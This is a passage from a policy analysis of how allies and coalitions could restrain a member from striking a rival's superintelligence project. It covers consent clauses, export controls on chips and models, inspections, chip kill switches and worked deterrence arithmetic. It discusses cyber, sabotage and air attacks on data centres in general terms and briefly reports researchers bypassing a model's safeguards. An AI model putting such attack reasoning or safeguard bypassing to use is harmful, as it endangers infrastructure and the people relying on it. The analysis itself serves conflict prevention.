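The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

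Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. On 12 November, the two governments were still developing a direct alert channel for serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to share methods for testing advanced models.

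These arrangements do not limit what either country may build. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The channel could still help in a crisis if one government used it to ask about a suspicious project or say that it did not support an ally's planned attack. For now, any effort to restrain an ally from attacking an AI project would have to rely on existing alliances.

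### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already been targets in war. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The first attacks came the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The company also said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones.

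Iran attacked the Gulf data centers in retaliation during a war that had already begun, and the sites provided ordinary cloud services, so these are not examples of a preventive attack on an AI project. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran chose the sites deliberately, partly because the US had made them useful to its military.

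These cases show that a state much weaker than the United States can put a large data centre out of use for months. But the customers who permanently lost data in the UAE had kept it in only one place. An AI developer that stored copies of its models elsewhere could still have them after losing a building.

### How much time an attack could buy

A government considering an attack would want to know how long the attack would delay its rival. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, as researchers find better methods. Suppose an attack destroys two-thirds of a project's chips and its researchers keep improving their methods at that pace. After one year, the surviving third could train a model that would have needed all the chips before the attack. If the attack destroyed nine-tenths of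 the chips, the same calculation gives a delay of about two years.

This rough estimate assumes that the project gets no replacement chips. New chips or faster research would shorten the delay, while the loss of key staff or data would lengthen it. In 1964 Robert Johnson expected an attack on China's nuclear programme to delay it by four or five years. An attacker that could delay an AI project by only one or two years might expect to strike again, and would need its partners' help for longer.

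### What partners would have to provide

The table compares three kinds of attack in general terms.

| What the attacker needs | Cyber operation | Sabotage | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Current knowledge of the project's computer systems | Knowledge of the site, its staff or its suppliers | The location and purpose of each important site |
| Reach | Usually no bases or overflight | Access to people or supplies | Range, and often refuelling, bases or overflight |
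| Weapons | Software that a capable state can develop itself | Little that a partner could withhold | Aircraft or missiles, often bought from a partner |
| Protection from retaliation | Less urgent while the attacker stays hidden | Less urgent while the attacker stays hidden | Urgent, because the target will probably identify the attacker |

A state with skilled cyber forces would mainly want intelligence from its partners. It might also want them to share the work, as the United States and Israel reportedly did with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Sabotage may need as little help as South Korea's 1967 raids on the North did.

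An air strike depends most on partners, though AI projects may be easier to bomb than some nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja write that leading data centres are too large and produce too much heat to be easily built underground. An attacker might therefore not need the heavy bombs that Israel lacked for Fordow. If the project were in the United States or China, distance, air defences and the danger of nuclear retaliation would be greater problems. A project in a small state without nuclear weapons would be a much easier target.

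Better security at AI projects could change which kind of attack a state chooses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Many states would need more help with a missile attack than with a cyber operation, so their partners would have more chances to refuse. But if the partners failed to stop it, the attack could start a war.

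### Three kinds of coalition member

A dependent ally relies on its patron for protection, weapons and much of its intelligence, as Taiwan did under Chiang Kai-shek. It would probably need help with every part of a long-range air strike. It might manage a small cyber operation or act of sabotage alone, but it would still want its patron's protection if the target found out who was responsible.

A nearly equal partner has its own aircraft, cyber forces and intelligence services. It could begin an attack alone, but would still depend on others for money, supplies or support afterward. Britain during the Suez crisis is the closest historical example, although it had tested a nuclear weapon four years earlier.

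An independent nuclear power can find and attack its target without outside help and can threaten nuclear retaliation if the target hits back. The United States and China are both independent nuclear powers, so the two leading members of MIRI's proposed coalition would have no patron. Some middle powers could also claim some independence. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that they gain leverage from a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back.

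A state may belong to different groups for different operations. Israel could destroy Osirak alone but not Fordow. A coalition would therefore have to consider both how powerful a member is and what help it would need for the particular attack it is planning.

The state with the strongest reason to attack might not belong to any coalition. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has its own nuclear forces and no patron that could withhold the means to attack.

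## Which levers would hold back a coalition member set on striking an AI project

Suppose a member of an enforcement coalition decides that a rival is close to building superintelligence and prepares to attack the rival's project. Its partners think it is mistaken, or at least acting too early. They could try the nine levers that patrons used in the historical cases. No published study has tested those levers on such an attack, so the judgements about AI below are inferences from those cases, except those attributed to a named author.

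The table rates each lever against an air strike.

| Lever | Dependent ally | Nearly equal partner | Independent nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent clause | Useful if other levers support it | Weak | Weak |
| Operational control | Strong | Unlikely to accept it | None |
| Withheld weapons and intelligence | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Economic pressure | Strong | Strong if the attack or its aftermath lasts for weeks | Limited |
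| Threat to withdraw protection | Strong if believed | Moderate | None |
| Reassurance | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Policy substitute | Useful | Useful | The most promising lever |
| Messages to the target | Can buy time | Can buy time | Can buy time |
| Work through the member's officials | Useful | Useful | Possible, but hard to arrange |

### Consent clauses and control of forces

Chiang Kai-shek's 1954 promise is the best precedent for a consent clause, though he kept it largely because he lacked ships. By itself, a clause would mainly give the partners a legal reason to refuse help and a clear breach to punish if the member attacked without their consent.

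A clause about AI would need to cover small raids, which Chiang's 1953 promise left out, because a small operation may be enough to damage an AI project. It would have to name cyber operations, sabotage and the seizure of chips.

The exception for self-defence would be harder to write. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and adds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. On that reading, almost any attack on an advanced project could count as self-defence, and a consent clause would restrain nobody. Partners could agree instead that a training run of any size does not trigger the exception. They would also have to answer requests for consent within a day or two, since a member that fears a sudden leap in AI will not wait for a long debate to finish.

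In South Korea, operational control gave an American general early warning of rash orders, but it did not cover the small teams that raided the North. Like those teams, cyber units are small and secret, and many belong to intelligence services that few governments would place under an ally's command.

A joint cyber staff might be more acceptable. It would give partners some warning, because planners from several countries would probably notice preparations. But it could also make an attack look approved. Averell Harriman guarded against this danger in 1962 by avoiding any appearance of joint planning with Chiang's staff.

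### Withheld weapons and intelligence

Israel needed American identification codes to strike Iraq safely in 1991 and American bombs to destroy Fordow. Heavy weapons would matter less against most AI projects. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that drones or missiles were enough to knock three Amazon data centres offline in March 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no current defence can protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. A patron could still refuse refuelling, bases and overflight, but a coalition member close to the target might need none of them.

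Intelligence would be a stronger lever, because the attacker has to know which building holds the dangerous training run and whether copies of the model exist elsewhere. Under the draft treaty, the coalition's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each run a separate verification effort. Other members aren't guaranteed the same access, so they might depend on one of the two for complete information.

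Withholding intelligence could backfire, however. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that states that can't see a rival's progress clearly might attack too early. A patron would do better to share its evidence on how advanced the project is and withhold the details needed to strike it. But the two overlap, because satellite images that show what a site is for also show where it is.

A patron could also refuse to share advanced AI models, which are another means of attack. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and in June 2026 it released the model only to a small group of partners for defensive work (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). A government without such a model could still mount a cyber operation, but it might need more time and more skilled people.

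### Economic pressure, chips and AI models

The pressure that halted Britain at Suez worked within days, put little burden on the United States at first and was easy to reverse. Cutting off access to AI models would have some of these advantages, as an American order in June 2026 showed, though that order had nothing to do with restraining an ally from war.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government told the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees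 fit, and describes AI models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence over allies.

An order against one country's government and companies would be easier to apply than one based on each user's nationality, but the target would have other suppliers. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support this, at least for the flaws that had worried the government, which several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find.

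Using the lever also encourages customers to escape it. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now lean at least slightly towards Chinese open-weight models. Users can download these models and run them themselves, so they keep working whatever the maker's government decides. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that a group of British companies had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* concludes that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability is large and allies find the terms of their dependence credible.

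Advanced chips are harder to replace than models, but cutting off the supply takes longer to have an effect, since a data centre keeps running on the chips it already has. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. It also requires a licence for chips going into data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

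The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop such companies from getting round existing controls by renting computers abroad (BIS, 2026). Restraining allies was not its stated purpose, but a government that already decides on each licence could delay one for a member that was preparing an attack.

A patron can withdraw only what it supplies, so chips are a poor lever against China, which the United States already denies many of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a dispute in Washington over whether to sell China more. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November, belongs to the camp that argues sales keep China dependent on American computing. The other camp wants to use the American lead while it lasts.

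Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would leave the United States with 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could range from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China makes. A more permissive policy would lower it to between 3 and 5. The permissive policy would help with restraint by giving Beijing something to lose, but it would also speed up a possible rival. Under either policy, the lever would weaken if China learned to make enough of its own chips.

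Withholding chips and models has a further drawback, because a member that fears a rival's lead in AI will be more afraid if its partners cut off its own supply. The patron should therefore tie the penalty to the attack and promise to restore supplies as soon as the member stands down. Money and trade may be better levers, since losing them does not put the member further behind in AI.

### Threats to withdraw protection

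Bismarck restrained Vienna by saying that Germany would not join a war Vienna started. A patron could say the same to an ally considering a strike on an AI project. The threat is credible only if the patron can stay out, and events in Iran in 2026 show how hard that may be.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said in March that the United States had known Israel would attack Iran and had expected Iran to respond by attacking American forces. The United States therefore struck first to reduce its casualties, according to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026). Rubio later suggested that the United States would have attacked anyway, and that Israel's plan explained only the timing.

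Just Security, a law journal, examines the legal side of this argument: that an ally's plan to attack makes the enemy's threat to the patron "imminent". If governments accepted that reasoning, a hawkish ally could give its patron a legal case for war by preparing to attack.

The target of a strike on an AI project might also retaliate against the whole coalition. After a cyber operation, it might not know which member was responsible and could blame the strongest. A patron that wanted to stay out of the conflict would have to move its exposed forces beforehand and tell the member exactly what help it would not get, as Robert Bowie advised for Korea in 1953.

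A coalition could also threaten to expel the member. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This rule is meant to stop the state from building superintelligence after it leaves, but it would also make leaving harder. Allies are easier to restrain when they have no other partners to turn to, so a coalition that is hard to leave would have more control over an angry member. That difficulty might deter some hawkish states from joining.

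### Reassurance

The patron can reassure the member by promising to protect it, or the rival can do so by promising not to use its AI against the member. The patron's promise did little to calm Chiang after China's first nuclear test, and it would do even less to calm a government that thought superintelligence could disarm its patron.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines reassurance from the rival, specifically how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that a government that means to exploit its lead can promise restraint now and break its word once it is strong enough. To prevent this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh what the government could gain from dominance, and ordinary damage to its reputation would be far too small. The other obstacle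 is that leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not bind whoever governs when the technology arrives.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which nobody is sure that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would abuse that advantage. The promise then only has to reduce fear enough that war looks worse than waiting. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack on other countries very difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted one. These would reassure a hawkish coalition member more than a promise would, but Patell and Guest consider the strongest versions speculative because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

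### Inspections, a verified pause and better defences

The most useful substitute for a strike would stop the dangerous work or show that it was not happening. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the suspected state and the state requesting the inspection would both have to approve the inspection team, so a worried member that requested an inspection would have a say in who carried it out. While the inspectors waited for entry, officials from other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

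This partly answers Ehud Olmert's objection in 2007 that exposure would give Syria time to protect its reactor. But unlike a reactor, a trained model can be moved out of its building over a network. Both the United States and China would also have to consent to an inspection.

Verification devices built into chips could check compliance continuously. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states add these devices to a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to show that they are following agreed rules. In the simplest version, the devices provide proof but do not enforce the rules. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including ending their own compliance.

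Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. A member with such a switch would have much less need for missiles, though it could use the switch just as rashly.

None of this would help if the project's government refused to take part, but a patron could then strengthen the member's defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to slow progress. A patron could extend that help to an anxious ally. The ineffective Patriot missiles of 1991 calmed Israel only because it could bear the attacks that got through. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy it will ask for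 better evidence that the defence works.

### Messages to the target and the member's own officials

A patron can ask the target to pause its work, admit inspectors or explain a suspicious training run. It can also tell the target that it does not support an attack, as American diplomats told China in Warsaw in 1962. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress.

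If the patron's message to the target is too detailed, it would reveal the member's plan. The target could then copy its models to other sites, strengthen its defences or speed up the work. Even a vague assurance that the patron is holding the member back may persuade the target that it is safe to continue. The patron should therefore ask the target for something in return, such as a pause long enough for an inspection. This would also give the patron something to show the member.

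Inside the member's government, the people most useful to a patron may be the scientists and intelligence analysts who judge how advanced the rival is. The South Korean generals of 1968 and Dan Shomron in 1991 knew their own forces better than the politicians did. In an AI crisis, the technical experts would know more than the politicians about the rival's progress. A patron could have its own experts review the evidence with them before ministers committed themselves.

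The draft treaty would protect officials and others who reported planned violations, and would oblige members to offer them asylum. Its examples are hidden chips and forbidden research. An attack that broke the treaty's limits on force should arguably count as a violation too, and saying so in the text would give partners another source of warning.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a member fears that a rival's AI project will cause it a loss of 1,000. A strike has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and success would halve the risk. The member would lose 30 to retaliation whether or not the strike succeeded.

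If the member puts the chance of the feared loss at 20 per cent, its expected loss is 200. A successful strike would reduce that by 100, so a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 60. Subtracting 30 for retaliation leaves the member 30 better off, so its partners can stop it with any penalty above 30. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Feared chance of the loss | Chance the strike succeeds | Gain from the strike before retaliation | Penalty needed to stop it |
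|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 60 | More than 30 |
| 80% | 60% | 240 | More than 210 |
| 80% | 10% | 40 | More than 10 |

Punishment is least reliable against the most frightened member. When the member's estimate of the danger rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it becomes seven times as large. The member must also believe the threat. If partners threaten a penalty of 300, a member that puts the danger at 80 per cent will still attack unless it thinks they are more than 70 per cent likely to carry out the threat.

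Withholding the means to attack reduces the gain from attacking, however frightened the member is. With no penalty, this member would strike once it put the chance of the loss it fears above 10 per cent. Cutting the strike's chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent raises that threshold to 60 per cent. A penalty would have to be 150 to have the same effect.

A substitute can work in two ways. If an inspection convinces the member that the chance of the loss is 20 per cent rather than 80, the penalty needed falls from 210 to 30. Alternatively, the partners might offer a verified pause that would reduce the member's expected loss by 120, provided the member does not attack. The member would lose that reduction by striking, so a penalty above 90 would be enough.

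In these figures, the only harm from a failed strike is retaliation, but a strike could also drive the work into hiding, as the attack on Osirak may have done in Iraq. In the example, the member also decides only once, though a real member could wait for better evidence or attack later. The example leaves out the harm and benefit to everyone else, and it assumes that leaders weigh such numbers at all.

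The figure of 30 for retaliation is also very low. Even a member certain of the loss would gain only 300 from this strike, so expected retaliation above 300 would deter it. An attack on the United States or China could easily bring retaliation that large. The hardest members to restrain may therefore be those that are considering a weak target or expect to remain hidden.

### A cyber operation that needs no help

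*Superintelligence Strategy* describes hackers quietly degrading a rival's training run so that the finished model performs badly, and insiders tampering with the training data. A capable state would need little help from a patron to do either.

Secrecy also weakens punishment. Suppose the frightened member in the example has a 50% chance of staying hidden, and suffers retaliation or a penalty only if someone identifies it. The penalty would then have to exceed 450 to deter it, more than twice the penalty needed to deter an open attack. Partners could do more by improving their ability to trace attacks than by announcing harsher penalties.

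A patron could still use substitutes and the member's own experts, since neither depends on controlling the operation. As a last resort, it could help the target fix the flaw that the member planned to exploit. That would stop the operation but probably end the member's trust, so a patron would likely do it only if it thought war was close.

### A member that hides its plans

A coalition could state in advance how it would penalize any unapproved attack. The threat would then apply even to a secret plan, like the one made at Sèvres, that the coalition had not discovered.

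The draft treaty asks members not to hide evidence about whether they are obeying its limits on AI, but it does not ask them to reveal plans for Protective Actions in advance. A duty to notify partners would give those partners time to object. But a member that planned to surprise its partners would probably ignore the duty, so members would still need to watch each other's preparations.

### A patron that wants the strike

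John F. Kennedy's officials were tempted by the idea of a Taiwanese raid on China's nuclear sites, and George W. Bush let Israel bomb the Syrian reactor. A patron might similarly welcome an ally's attack on an AI project, especially one it could deny ordering. Its public objections would then not restrain the ally, which would notice that they carried no penalty.

The danger may be greatest when the patron is ahead in AI. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely, but that a state trying to preserve a monopoly is more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. The leading power could thus have the strongest motive to attack and the least interest in restraining an ally willing to attack.

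Restraint would then have to come from elsewhere. Legislators might block money for the operation; members of Congress helped keep the United States out of Indochina in 1954. Other coalition members could refuse the use of their bases. Doubt about whether an attack would work might be the best protection, as it was in 1964, and planners would have good reason to doubt a strike on an AI project. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

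### A coalition with no patron

If the hawkish member is the United States or China, no one can restrain it by withholding protection or the means to attack. The main restraint would be fear of the target's response. But weaker members would still have something to offer or refuse. Britain was able to stop American intervention at Dien Bien Phu because Washington had made British participation a condition. A coalition could try to create a similar condition by getting its leading members to promise their own legislatures that they would not attack without a vote of the other members.

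The members of a coalition of middle powers might together have plenty of economic leverage, but each would prefer that another take the losses from punishing a partner. To avoid this, they could agree beforehand on automatic penalties, such as suspending the attacker from shared computing centres and refusing to defend it against retaliation. These would be more credible than penalties that governments had to negotiate during a crisis. But they could also punish a member that turned out to be right about the threat, so the agreement would need a way to lift them quickly after a review.

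For the two strongest powers, substitutes for an attack are the most promising lever because they work even when no one is stronger than the state being restrained. The American and Chinese governments would each have less reason to attack if they could verify that the other had paused.

### Is it desirable to hold a member back?

The strongest reason for restraint is that the member may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To uphold its threat, the state might fire missiles at the site and risk nuclear war. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, since he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps. If he is right, delay would usually do less harm than the hawkish member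 fears and give its partners time to check the evidence.

One argument against restraining an ally is that limits on AI may depend on a credible threat of attack. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness" of their agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that a system based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A patron that takes away its ally's ability to strike may therefore remove part of what keeps a rival within the limits.

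In Delaney's account of the deterrence argument, the United States would back down because it expected China to sabotage the American AI project. The argument would fail if American planners thought that China's partners would restrain China.

There is some theoretical support for leaving an ally somewhat willing to fight. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2014) uses a model to show that the boldness an alliance gives its members can prevent wars, because an aggressor may leave a target alone if it expects the target to fight back. But the target in the model is defending itself, whereas the bold ally in an AI dispute might attack a project that was within the agreed limits.

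That possibility weakens the case for leaving members free to strike. A threat encourages a rival to obey only if obeying keeps the rival safe. If any frightened member might attack a lawful project by mistake, the rival gains less from staying within the limits and has more reason to hide or protect its work. Restraining hasty members could therefore make the coalition's threat more effective, provided the coalition was also willing to act on a proven violation.

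Much therefore depends on how quickly the coalition can decide. If a recursion took months, partners could insist on an inspection and still have time to act, but if it took days, waiting for the inspection might protect the violator. The case for restraint is strongest when the evidence is disputed and the rival is letting inspectors in. It is much weaker when the rival has openly exceeded the limits and refuses inspection. A patron that still held its ally back would then need another way to stop the project.
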